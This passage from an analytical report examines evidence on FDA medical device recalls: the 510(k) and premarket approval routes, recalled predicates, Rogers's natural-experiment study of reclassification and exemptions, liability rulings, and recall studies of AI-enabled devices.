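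The recall rate for plastic surgery devices ranged from 4.1 percent for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6 percent for implants and the hardware that holds tissue in place. After adjusting for time on the market, the implants had 3.64 times the recall hazard of the lasers. This gap is wider than the one between the 510(k) and premarket approval pathways, but it depends on only six recalled implants. The estimate for surgical mesh, 2.46 times the hazard of lasers, is more reliable because it is based on 30 recalls.

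These differences probably have little to do with how strictly the devices were reviewed. An implant stays in the body and bears loads for years, while a laser touches the patient for a few minutes. A study comparing well-tested devices with poorly tested ones has to use similar kinds of device, or it may mostly measure the difference between implants and lasers.

The recalls also varied widely in size and seriousness. One company recalled two laser consoles because a label lacked a required danger symbol. Allergan recalled about four million textured tissue expanders, which are used in breast reconstruction, because their surface was linked to a rare cancer.

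### New devices based on recalled ones

Two studies published on the same day in January 2023 examined what happens to devices whose predicates had been recalled. Both cover only devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) started with 156 devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 through 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1 percent) had used a predicate with a Class I recall. On its own, this percentage has the same weakness as the 71 percent figure, because it leaves out devices that never had a recall.

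The researchers matched predicates that had Class I recalls with similar predicates that had none, then compared the later devices based on each group. Devices based on recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a Class I recall. The confidence interval is 3.59 to 11.40, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The absolute risk is still fairly low. In Dubin and colleagues' sample, 0.8 percent of all 510(k) devices had a Class I recall. If that rate holds for devices whose predicates were not recalled, a ratio of 6.40 would put the rate for devices based on recalled predicates at about 5 percent.

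In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) used a much larger sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 through 2018. They wrote a program to find the predicates named in each public file, then checked for Class I and Class II recalls through 2020. Makers had recalled 4,007 devices, or 11.4 percent.

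About 94 percent of the devices cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8 percent that cited three or more such predicates had a recall rate 9.31 percentage points higher than devices that cited none. That nearly doubles the average risk, but only about 280 devices were in this group. If the recalled predicates caused the entire difference, keeping them out of those applications would have prevented about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

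Everhart and colleagues also found that devices citing more predicates had more recalls. The recall rate rose by 1.25 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in the number of predicates. This fits the history of the ASR hip, whose maker compared each feature with different predicates, but complicated devices may both need more predicates and break more often. Recalls were slightly less common among devices whose newest predicate had been on the market longer. The faults of an older predicate have had more time to appear, so a maker who picks one has more evidence about how well it works.

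The researchers called their analysis exploratory, and Medical Xpress (2023) reported that they still saw value in the 510(k) route.

#### What the critics said

Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, called the two studies a warning to manufacturers but did not find them alarming. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports his reasons. Many recalls are corrections that make the product sound again, so it can reasonably serve as a predicate. A recall can also result from a later change that has no bearing on the version the new device resembles. And a reviewer can't consider a recall that hasn't happened yet.

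Henry's point about corrections applies mainly to Everhart and colleagues' study, which included Class II recalls. He accepted that Class I recalls deserve concern, and Kadakia and colleagues counted only those. Everhart and colleagues also looked at ongoing recalls, which might seem not to have been fixed yet, but GAO found delays in closing recalls, so a recall can stay officially open long after the work is done.

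Henry was less convincing when he said that a predicate counts as safe and effective because it has been cleared and is on the market. Clearance shows that a device matched an earlier one, so this argument assumes what critics of the 510(k) process doubt.

A bigger difficulty is that some kinds of device are recalled often, whatever their predicates. Citeline attributes a rise in Class I recalls to infusion pumps, ventilators and automated defibrillators. A new infusion pump will nearly always cite an older infusion pump, so recalled devices would often have recalled predicates even if no maker ever copied a fault. Matching should remove some of this effect, but how much depends on how closely the matched devices resemble each other.

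If the same company built both devices, both may also have been recalled because they came from a badly run factory or because the company has an unusually careful safety department. Or they may share the faulty part, which is the explanation that should worry the FDA most. The studies don't separate these possibilities.

The FDA replied that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be set against the more than 120,000 devices that have gone through the pathway, according to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023). The agency was right to compare recalls with the number of devices, but the total it chose makes the recall rate look low. The recalls come from five years, while the devices appear to cover a much longer period and presumably include many that nobody sells anymore. Dubin and colleagues followed devices from the date of clearance and found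 that 0.8 percent had Class I recalls, several times the share implied by the FDA's figures.

The small total also doesn't refute the finding that one identifiable group has a much higher risk. Diana Zuckerman, the 2011 study's lead author, told Herper that the problem was "relatively easy to identify." A recalled predicate can be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the higher risk. A reviewer can ask what went wrong and whether the new device has the same part, and asking costs far less than a clinical trial.

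In an accompanying editorial, Kramer and Yeh asked why a device under recall should be allowed as a predicate, as FDAnews reported in *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. Barring such devices as predicates would take an act of Congress, according to ScienceBlog. In September 2023 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*.

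Both predicate studies bear only indirectly on the effect of weaker evidence, because they compare devices with troubled and untroubled predicates, not devices with and without patient studies. The results fit the theory that faults can pass down a chain of comparisons, but they don't show whether a trial would have caught those faults.

Newer methods could address that question more directly. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) describes a system that extracts details from 510(k) files, such as the predicate and the type of validation study, and links them to later injury reports. In a check on 78 devices, the system's results for details other than the predicate matched a person's about 80 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 86 percent of the time.

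### Changes to devices with premarket approval

On the stricter route, researchers can compare devices by how often makers changed them. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* estimated that one more supplement a year was associated with a 28 percent higher hazard of any recall and a 32 percent higher hazard of a Class I recall. These estimates adjust for whether the device was for the heart, which was independently associated with 3.5 times the hazard of a Class I recall.

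Records in the database sometimes suggest that a supplement may have led to a recall. In 2010 the FDA approved a supplement that changed the design of the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II heart pump. In 2012 the pump had a Class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. The recall entry doesn't mention the supplement, and for most recalls nobody has published an analysis that would establish such a connection.

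The overall pattern is harder to interpret. Two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes, such as sterilization, but the most common cause of recalls was device design, which accounted for 29 percent of all recalls and 53 percent of Class I recalls. If supplements were the main cause of recalls, one might expect more recalls over manufacturing. Devices that doctors use heavily also tend to have more supplements and more complaints. One heart pump, the HeartWare, had 26 recalls.

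Panel-track supplements, the only kind that always requires clinical data, were not independently linked to recalls. Because these supplements involve riskier changes, the study suggests that the clinical data may have had some protective effect. That is possible, but 111 of the 132 panel-track supplements were for labeling, which often means approval for a new use, and only 18 were for design. Nearly all of the 1,635 design changes went through lighter review. With so few clinically tested design changes to compare with the rest, the lack of a link is weak evidence that testing protected patients.

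### Stronger trials and later recalls

The most direct evidence comes from *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), which compared 193 PMA devices by the strength of their trials. The FDA had approved the devices over about a decade, and according to RAPS, 68 of them (35.2 percent) had serious recalls. That total must include recalls below Class I, because no group in the study had a Class I rate that high.

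Class I recalls were most common among devices that the FDA had approved on uncontrolled single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. Of these devices, 33.3 percent had a Class I recall, compared with 12.4 percent and 6.3 percent of devices approved on the other trial designs. We would expect this pattern if weak trials let bad devices through.

The same pattern would appear if makers use uncontrolled trials for the riskiest devices. When a device is the first treatment for a deadly condition, there may be nothing suitable to compare it with, and such devices may have more serious recalls for reasons unrelated to trial design. RAPS gives no group sizes, so 33.3 percent could be 20 of 60 devices or 3 of 9.

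Recalls had no significant link to most other measures of the evidence, which makes the result on trial design less persuasive. A team that checks 20 features unrelated to recalls will find about one that looks significant by chance. Recalls were also linked to whether the FDA had required a study after approval. The agency tends to order such studies when it has doubts about a device, and the studies can uncover faults, so this link may reflect both the device's risk and the attention it received.

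Mooghali and colleagues also traced 71.7 percent of the recalls to premarket causes, meaning problems that arose before the device went on sale. This seems at first to conflict with the weak links between recalls and trial quality. If most faults were already there when the FDA reviewed the device, better trials should have found them.

The two findings are consistent because a fault can exist before approval without showing up in a trial. Suppose a design flaw makes a device fail in 1 of every 500 patients. If 185 people, the median in Zheng and colleagues' sample, receive the device in a trial, the chance of at least one failure is only 31 percent. In a randomized trial of the same size, about half the participants would receive the device, and the chance would drop to about 17 percent.

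Randomization makes a trial better at showing whether a device helps patients more than the alternative. It does little to expose rare mechanical faults, because detecting them depends more on how many people have the device and for how long. A study could therefore rate as strong by the usual measures and still miss most of the faults that lead to recalls.

The labels for causes are also rough. The FDA assigns them after a device has failed, and *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that several overlapped. The agency attributed the recall of a brain aneurysm device to "process control," although the maker said the device could fracture during implantation. Someone else might have called that a design fault, so the 71.7 percent is best read as "most" rather than as an exact share.

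Another reason for caution about the links the study didn't find is that all 193 devices had won premarket approval. The study therefore mostly compares weaker trials with better ones, and it can't show what would happen if makers ran no trials at all. It is also fairly small. If half of the devices had strong evidence and a true recall rate of 30 percent, and the other half had weak evidence and a true rate of 40 percent, a study of this size would miss the difference about two times in three.

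Mooghali and colleagues concluded that the FDA needs to monitor devices more closely after sale. Closer monitoring makes sense for faults that are too rare or too slow to show up in a trial of ordinary size. For a part that wears out, such as the Fidelis lead, a better bench test might help more. Most of these studies measured how strong the clinical evidence was or whether a predicate had a recall, so they can't show how many recalls better bench tests would have prevented.

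## Natural experiments in loosening device rules

Following the same type of device under two sets of rules gives better evidence of what testing does than comparing the two main routes to market. The FDA sometimes makes this possible by moving a type of device to a lower class while leaving similar types where they are.

Suppose the FDA relaxes its rules for one type of contact lens, and reported injuries from that lens then rise from 10 a year to 14. Some or all of that rise may be due to more people wearing lenses. But if reported injuries from a similar lens with unchanged rules rose from 10 to 13 over the same years, injuries from the relaxed type rose by one more a year. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes any fixed difference between the two lenses and the effect of anything that affected both equally. The estimate is misleading if something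 else changed for only one of them at about the same time.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) applied this method to four decades of FDA decisions, linking them to patents, insurance claims and injury reports. Rogers found that looser rules brought many more products and companies into the market, but his findings on safety are harder to interpret.

### The rule changes and the comparison groups

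Rogers studied two kinds of change. In the first, the FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II, so that makers could use the 510(k) instead of premarket approval. These devices include soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines, spinal fusion devices and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k).

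In the second, the FDA stopped requiring a 510(k) for more than 100 low-risk device types, such as ventilator tubing and hospital beds. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Reclassification and Exemption From Premarket Notification for Certain Classified Devices* (1996) moved 111 types from Class II to Class I. Its *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1998) exempted other types from review but left them in Class II. Rogers describes all of these changes as moves from Class II to Class I, but "exemption" is a better word for the whole group.

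Rogers excluded device types that were moved out of Class III at companies' request, because a company may time its request to when it has new products ready. Patents for those device types jumped in the same year the move was announced. The FDA's own timing is harder to predict. It took ten years to announce the change for soft contact lenses, partly because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential files.

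He compared the affected types with three groups:

- **Matched types** had similar numbers of patents, injuries or other outcomes over the previous five years, and the FDA never reclassified them.
- **Intuitive controls** have a similar medical use. For daily-wear contact lenses, Rogers used extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III.
- **Later-treated types** went through the same kind of change after the study period, so the FDA eventually judged them suitable for it too.

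Rogers prefers the matched device types as controls. A good control should follow the same trend as the affected type until the rules change, and he found no significant difference in trends before the change.

### More products and more companies

The table gives the main estimates per device type per year, relative to matched types.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Exemption from 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
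| Patents filed | 8.3 before, up 11.6 | 16.5 before, up 10.4 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 before, up 3.0 | No data, because makers no longer submit |
| Hospitalizations reported | 0.25 before, up 3.0 | 0.14 before, down 1.8 |
| Deaths reported | 0.08 before, up 0.9 (borderline) | 0.21 before, down 0.4 (borderline) |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down about 27% |

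Rogers gives the fall in prices as 32 percent, but a drop of 0.32 on the logarithmic scale he uses is about 27 percent.

After the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, patents and submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent, depending on the measure and the control group. Submissions from companies new to the FDA went from about one every 14 years for each device type to about one every two years. Submissions from the least experienced firms rose by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. This is what theory predicts if the cost of approval had been keeping small firms out.

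In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler criticized much of an earlier version of the study but accepted that a device's class can have a big effect on patents and entry. The patent figures somewhat overstate the growth in devices. When Rogers used an AI model to screen out patents for other technologies, such as drugs, the increase shrank by about a third. Some of the early jump in submissions probably came from products that companies had already developed or were already selling in Europe.

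### Injuries after moves out of Class III

Rogers concludes that serious injuries did not rise consistently after the FDA moved devices to Class II, but his tables also support a more worrying reading. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of one every four years. The estimate is nearly the same with all three control groups, though it is statistically significant only with the matched device types. When Rogers reran the analysis with a different standard method, the rise was significant with all three. In slides for an earlier version of the study, he wrote in a heading that moving devices to Class II may decrease product safety.

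Hospitalizations may have risen because more patients used the devices, even if the devices were no more dangerous. If two of 1,000 patients using a device are hospitalized one year, and eight of 4,000 are hospitalized in a later year, the risk to each patient hasn't changed. Submissions of new devices roughly quadrupled, so use may have grown a lot too. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to calculate injuries per patient. With only 12 types, one problematic product could also account for much of the average.

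Rogers's cost-benefit calculation weighs 1.08 extra deaths a year for each device type, valued at $10 million per death, against a benefit of $32 million from new patents. The estimate of deaths ranges from 0.3 fewer to 2.4 more. The benefit is also uncertain. Rogers assumed that a fifth of the patents' stock-market value was a gain to society, and Fiedler questioned both that fraction and the omission of research costs.

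### Injuries after exemptions

More surprisingly, exempting low-risk device types from review seemed to make them safer. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would have been without the exemption.

Rogers's figures imply that hospitalization reports for the exempted types rose about fivefold, from 0.14 to roughly 0.7 a year per type, and would have reached between 1.8 and 2.5 without the exemption. Since a type with 0.14 reports a year cannot have 1.8 fewer, the estimated reduction means that reports for the exempted types grew more slowly than those for other devices.

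Fiedler suggested a reason why reports grew so much. The FDA's injury database did not include reports from manufacturers until 1996, the year of the first large group of exemptions. Suppose an exempted type injures 10 people every year and its control injures 20. If the database captures 1 percent of injuries before 1996 and 20 percent afterwards, recorded injuries rise from 0.1 to 2 a year for the exempted type and from 0.2 to 4 for the control. The method assumes that, without the exemption, the exempted type would have risen by 3.8, as the control did, to 3.9. It would therefore show a fall of nearly half, even though the actual number of injuries had not changed.

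The danger is real because the FDA chose device types for exemption partly for their low injury counts. Other types that looked similar in the sparse early data may have been riskier all along. Fiedler added that the similar trends before 1996 are less reassuring than they seem because there were so few reports to compare.

Rogers addressed some of this in the December 2025 version of the study. As Fiedler had suggested, he looked separately at reports from sources other than manufacturers, and found that serious events declined there too, relative to the controls. He also divided injuries by the number of procedures for the 15 exempted device types he could link to insurance claims, including hospital beds and several blood tests, and the decline was at least as strong. These types were exempted after 1996, when manufacturers' reports were already in the database, but the claims cover only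 two years before the change.

Recall data, which begin in 2000, also suggest that safety improved, but only after a delay. The exempted types had about as many recalls as their controls until roughly seven years after the exemption, and about half as many after that. Safer designs may take years to reach patients, but a gap that appears after seven years could also have other causes. The change in the database probably makes the safety gain look larger than it was, but these checks make it less likely that the change explains the entire gain.

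The estimates have also changed considerably between versions. The estimated fall in severe events was 25 percent in the earlier slides. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers used claims from one university hospital system and reported that procedure prices fell by 40 percent after devices moved from Class III to Class II. That effect disappeared with national claims data. The growth in patents and entry has been large in every version.

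In 2015 the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 Class II device types. This round of exemptions gives cleaner evidence because manufacturers' reports had entered the database long before. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalizations, deaths or other serious events, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years. Because such events are rare, Rogers could have missed a small effect. But this is probably the best evidence on what exempting low-risk devices does today, and it suggests neither much harm nor a gain in safety.

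### Did clearance protect makers from lawsuits?

Rogers attributes the difference between the 1990s and 2015 to liability. In his account, 510(k) clearance used to protect device makers from lawsuits. The exemptions of the 1990s removed that protection, so makers had to take more care. By 2015 clearance no longer protected them, so exemptions did not have this effect.

Differences between companies fit this account. Large firms filed more patents that mentioned safety, and their serious events fell more than those of small firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. But the evidence covers only publicly traded companies, and the "small" firms are the smallest third of those. Large firms may also have improved more because they had bigger research departments.

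The legal history is a more serious problem for the theory. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. If a jury's verdict counts as such a requirement, federal law preempts, or blocks, the lawsuit. Two Supreme Court cases settled much of how preemption applies to devices.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, which the FDA had cleared through a 510(k) in 1982. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected Medtronic's argument that the clearance amounted to a federal design requirement and so blocked her suit. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) and 1,200 on a premarket approval, and it quoted a lower court's description of the 510(k) as "focused on equivalence, not safety." The FDA had also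 warned Medtronic by letter that clearance was not approval.

The Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) reached the opposite result for devices with premarket approval. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on the label. The FDA had approved the catheter after reviewing its safety and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved. The Court held that these federal requirements blocked state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Patients can still sue if a maker broke the federal rules, because such a claim adds no new requirement.

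The dates matter for Rogers's explanation:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1996 | The FDA's exemption of 111 types took effect |
| June 1996 | *Lohr* let patients sue over 510(k) devices |
| January 1998 | The FDA exempted 62 more types |
| February 2008 | *Riegel* blocked most suits over devices with premarket approval |
| 2015 | The FDA exempted more than 200 further types |

Even before *Lohr*, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the 510(k) process protected manufacturers from lawsuits. A footnote in *Lohr* lists courts on both sides. In 1995, in separate cases against the same company, Mentor, one court found that the process could block suits and another found that it could not. This conflicts with a legal article, quoted in Rogers's slides, which states that "virtually every court" protected Class II devices before 1996.

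*Lohr* removed most of the remaining protection from tort claims. Five days later, the headline of The Gray Sheet's *Supreme Court Medtronic v. Lohr Ruling Leaves Possibility of Tort Claim Preemption* (1996) described protection for 510(k) devices as eliminated. The devices that the FDA exempted in February 1996 therefore lost their protection only about four months before those that stayed under review. In 1998, the FDA exempted 62 device types, 19 months after *Lohr*.

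Rogers's reasoning about 2015 implies that the 1998 exemptions would not have improved safety either. But the 15 device types in his per-procedure check, which are among his best evidence of a safety gain, all came from after 1996.

Part of the theory could still be right. Courts may have taken time to apply *Lohr*, and some Class II devices kept their protection from lawsuits because the FDA had written special controls for them. *Lohr* could also have caused the safety gain. Some of Rogers's controls were Class I devices that never had this protection, so a comparison with them would reflect any extra care that makers took after the ruling. In that case, lawsuits made devices safer, but patients would have had the same benefit if the FDA had kept its reviews.

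The later-treated types offer a rough test of whether liability explains the gain, because they stayed under the 510(k) until 2019 but lost their liability shield on the same day as the other types. If liability is the explanation, the exempted types should do little better than the later-treated ones. The estimated difference is 3.4 hospitalizations a year, which is larger than the difference with the matched types but imprecise.

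Moves from Class III to Class II also fit the liability explanation poorly. At least eight of the 12 came after *Lohr*, when 510(k) clearance no longer offered much protection from lawsuits but premarket approval still could. Makers of those devices should have faced more liability and taken more care, but hospitalizations appear to have risen. The special controls that usually accompany such a move may have preserved some of the protection from lawsuits, which is roughly what Rogers's model assumes.

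The liability explanation is plausible in principle, but this history is weak evidence for it. *Riegel* also limits how far it can apply to high-risk devices, because liability protection comes with premarket approval, whether the maker won that approval with a large randomized trial or a single uncontrolled study. If the FDA accepts less evidence for a pacemaker, patients don't gain any extra right to sue.

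The law could still change for cleared devices. DRI (2017), an association of defense lawyers, argued that courts should reconsider *Lohr* because the 510(k) process had evolved since the FDA reviewed Lohr's pacemaker lead in 1982. If courts agreed, makers would gain protection from lawsuits without having to supply more evidence than they do now.

### When a technology is old enough

Rogers's other explanation is the maturity of the technology. Testing a new technology before sale is valuable because it can reveal ways of failing that nobody knows about yet. After decades of use, engineers understand most of the failures and can write standards to prevent them, so a review before sale adds less.

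To test this, Rogers dated each device type from its first published study, patent or FDA submission, and found that older types did better after the rules changed. He estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II harms safety if the type is less than about 30 years old and improves it if the type is older. For exemptions, the threshold is about 63 years. More than 80 percent of current Class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63, so he sees many candidates for lighter rules.

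The idea is sensible, but the ages are too uncertain to serve as cutoffs. The 30-year figure is an average across very different products, and it comes from only 25 device types, including some that companies had petitioned to reclassify. In Rogers's regression, the break-even age is nearly 50 years for heart devices and under 20 for a broad "other" category, if one ignores a few small adjustments. For exemptions, the link with age is borderline significant on Rogers's main measure and not significant on a count of serious events.

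Rogers chose this measure, the share of all injury and malfunction reports that are serious, because it partly allows for changes in how much people use a device. But the share can fall while serious injuries rise. If a device type goes from 10 serious reports out of 100 to 12 out of 150, its share drops from 10 to 8 percent.

The age of a device type is also a poor guide to how much anyone knows about a new model. The DePuy ASR hip belonged to a type over 30 years old, but its combination of features was new. One bad model doesn't disprove an average, but it is a reason to consider both how old a type is and how much the design has changed.

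### High-risk devices in Europe and the United States

Europe long let high-risk devices onto the market with less evidence than the FDA required. The same stent or heart valve could be on sale under both sets of rules, which allows a comparison that Rogers's events mostly can't provide. Grennan and Town's study of US and European rules covers high-risk heart devices. Fiedler considers Rogers's findings on patents and entry broadly consistent with that study, and Rogers cites it for the view that review before sale is a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products.

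Launch order biases comparisons of device safety between Europe and the United States. If a stent goes on sale in Europe three years before it reaches the United States, European doctors will usually find its faults first, even if it is no worse than a stent that launched in America. A count of safety alerts could then make Europe's rules look more dangerous than they are. American patients may also benefit from the delay, because the FDA and US doctors can learn from what happened to Europeans. In that case, some of the apparent safety benefit of strict American rules would depend on another region having looser ones.

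### Which devices the results cover

The 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II include three implants: spinal fusion devices, artificial blood vessels and devices that block a blood vessel. None of the 12 sustains life. The FDA chose them because it believed special controls could manage their risks. Fiedler warned that they have very different profiles from the devices that stayed in Class III. Their record is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the FDA moved pacemakers or heart valves to Class II.

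The exempted types carried even less risk, and only two of them were implants. For the 1998 exemptions, the FDA looked for device types that it understood well and that had no reported deaths in previous years. Any change also had to be easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk. Users can notice a new side rail on a hospital bed, for example, but not a thinner wire in a heart lead.

The moves to a lower device class that Rogers studied also differ from the least-burdensome provisions. When the FDA moves a device type to a lower class, it first studies that type and often writes special controls for it. The least-burdensome provisions limit requests for evidence about every device, including those whose failures nobody yet understands.

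Rogers has suggested extending the exemptions much further. In the Cato brief, he estimated that exempting all 2,500 or so Class II types could be worth as much as $55 billion a year. He based this partly on his finding that the riskiest of the exempted types improved the most. Fiedler found the similarity across types of different risk somewhat reassuring, subject to the problems with the injury data. But he asked why the FDA had put the exempted types and their matched controls in different classes if they were so alike.

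## Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Most of the device types that Rogers studied had been familiar to the FDA for decades. AI-enabled devices are newer, but nearly all have reached the market through the same 510(k) test, so their recalls are early evidence of how that test works for AI.

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's public list had 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026. The agency had cleared 1,553 (96 percent) by 510(k), granted 40 De Novo requests and approved 21 devices through premarket approval. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and according to Mesko, none used generative AI. The true total is probably higher. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and doesn't claim that it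 is exhaustive.

### What the public files contain

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public records for the 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. For 505 of them (56 percent), the record mentioned a clinical performance study, which tests how well a device works in a clinical setting. For 218, the maker stated that there was no such study. For the other 180, the record didn't indicate whether there was one.

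Even when a device had been studied, the public record often omitted basic information about the study. It gave the design for fewer than half of the 505 studied devices. Of the studies with a stated design, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized trials. Only 183 of the 505 files gave the device's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly identifies. Separate results for men and women were available for 145 devices, and results by age for 117.

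A retrospective study is less of a weakness for AI software than for a hip implant. A maker can get a good estimate of a program's accuracy by running it on 5,000 stored scans with known diagnoses, but it can't test a new hip on past patients. Running the program on stored scans doesn't test how doctors use its results, though. Missing details about who was in the study are a bigger problem for a hospital, because without them it can't judge whether the software will suit its patients.

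Evidence that AI devices improve patients' health is much rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had results on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

### Clearing AI against software without AI

A predicate doesn't have to use AI. Suppose an old program measures the volume of a heart chamber using hand-written rules for finding edges in an image. A company builds a new program that does this with a neural network trained on 10,000 scans. The intended use is the same but the technology is different, so the FDA's reviewers ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety. They might well decide that it doesn't, because either program could get the volume wrong. The company then shows that both programs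 agree with cardiologists' measurements on 200 scans, and the FDA clears the new one.

The next company can cite the neural network as its predicate, and so on. Researchers call the map of these citations a predicate network. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger published an early study of these networks, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023).

The comparison in the invented example can also miss failures caused by gaps in the training data. A neural network may fail on a make of scanner that was absent from its training scans. The old program's rules don't depend on training data, so its long record of safe use provides little evidence about this kind of failure. Reviewers would catch such a failure only if the 200 test scans came from a good mix of scanners.

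A program's task can also change along the chain. One program might mark suspicious spots on a scan, and a later one might score how likely each spot is to be cancer. The second needs a different kind of test, because a program that is good at finding spots can still be bad at judging them. The FDA made this argument in 2026, when a company asked it to exempt some radiology software from review.

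### Two studies of AI recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Ren and colleagues (2026), used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Both recall studies drew on the FDA's list and share most of their devices, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

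| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled at least once | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalls counted through | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Adjusts for whether the device includes hardware | No | Yes |
| Devices without a clinical study | 2.8 times the odds of a recall | 4.91% risk of recall within a year, against 3.69% with a study |

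Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events among their 60 recalled devices, and 43 percent of them came within a year of clearance. Part of that share may reflect how new AI devices are. By Mesko's figures, about 42 percent of those authorized by the end of 2024 were authorized in the previous two years, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can only have had an early recall.

But the early peak remains after correcting for this. Lee and colleagues estimated that makers recall 3.4 percent of AI devices in the first year, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five. The rate therefore falls to less than 1 percent a year by the fourth and fifth years. Many of the faults behind these recalls were presumably there from the start, and more testing before sale might have caught some of them. The five-year figure is not obviously worse than the 10.7 percent Dubin and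 colleagues found for 510(k) devices in general, which they followed for two to twelve years.

Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other devices. These companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too soon. But many of the big scanner manufacturers are publicly traded, and the analysis didn't adjust for hardware. Large companies also have more customers to notice a fault.

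Lee's co-author Tinglong Dai, quoted in Healthcare Dive, explained the missing studies by saying "it's not required, and so people don't do it." Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts this behavior for a maker that tests only to win approval. But Dai's explanation can't be complete, because more than half of the files Windecker and colleagues read did report a study. Some makers may have wanted the results for their customers, and in other cases the FDA may have asked for them.

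### Why the gap shrinks

The two studies' results are similar before any adjustment. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8 percent) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 3.0, close to the odds ratio of 2.8 that Lee and colleagues reported. After adjustment, the estimated one-year recall risks are 4.91 percent without a study and 3.69 percent with one, a ratio of about 1.3.

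Hardware is probably the main reason. Makers had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1 percent of software-only devices. A scanner's power supply or moving parts can lead to a recall that has nothing to do with AI.

Suppose half of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with one in ten of those with a study. At those recall rates, makers would recall 7.1 percent of the first group and 3.1 percent of the second, even if the studies had no effect on recalls. The hardware shares are invented, but they produce a gap much like the real one.

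The adjusted model probably overcorrects. Its 30 or so factors include problems that users reported after the device went on sale and safety notices that makers issued in Europe. Suppose a maker skips the clinical study, doctors complain about wrong readings, and the maker sends out a safety notice and then recalls the device. The model will tend to attribute the recall to the complaints and the notice, although the missing study may have led to both. The model also assumes that most factors have little effect. This is a sensible guard against false alarms with only 43 recalls, but it shrinks the estimates of weak effects that are real.

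The adjusted risks are also very uncertain, ranging from 1.63 to 16.81 percent without a study and from 1.15 to 12.67 percent with one. Both ranges include the same uncertainty about how often this sort of device is recalled, so their overlap doesn't prove that studies are useless. The hazard ratio is a better guide. For devices whose files didn't mention whether there was a study, it was 1.39, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with either a slight benefit or considerable harm from a missing study.

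Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1. The more common threshold is about 97.5 percent. With more than 30 factors in the model, a few that don't matter are likely to pass the 80 percent threshold.

They also link recalls to missing information rather than to a stated lack of studies. If testing prevented recalls, devices whose makers said they had no study should have been recalled at least as often as those with missing information. The difference between the two groups is small and may be due to chance, or a vague file may be a sign of a careless company.

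Devices without a reported study probably have somewhat more recalls than similar devices with one. The ratio may be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and no effect is still possible. Comparing only the 664 software-only devices would help, but makers had recalled just 14 of them.

### When accuracy fades without anyone noticing

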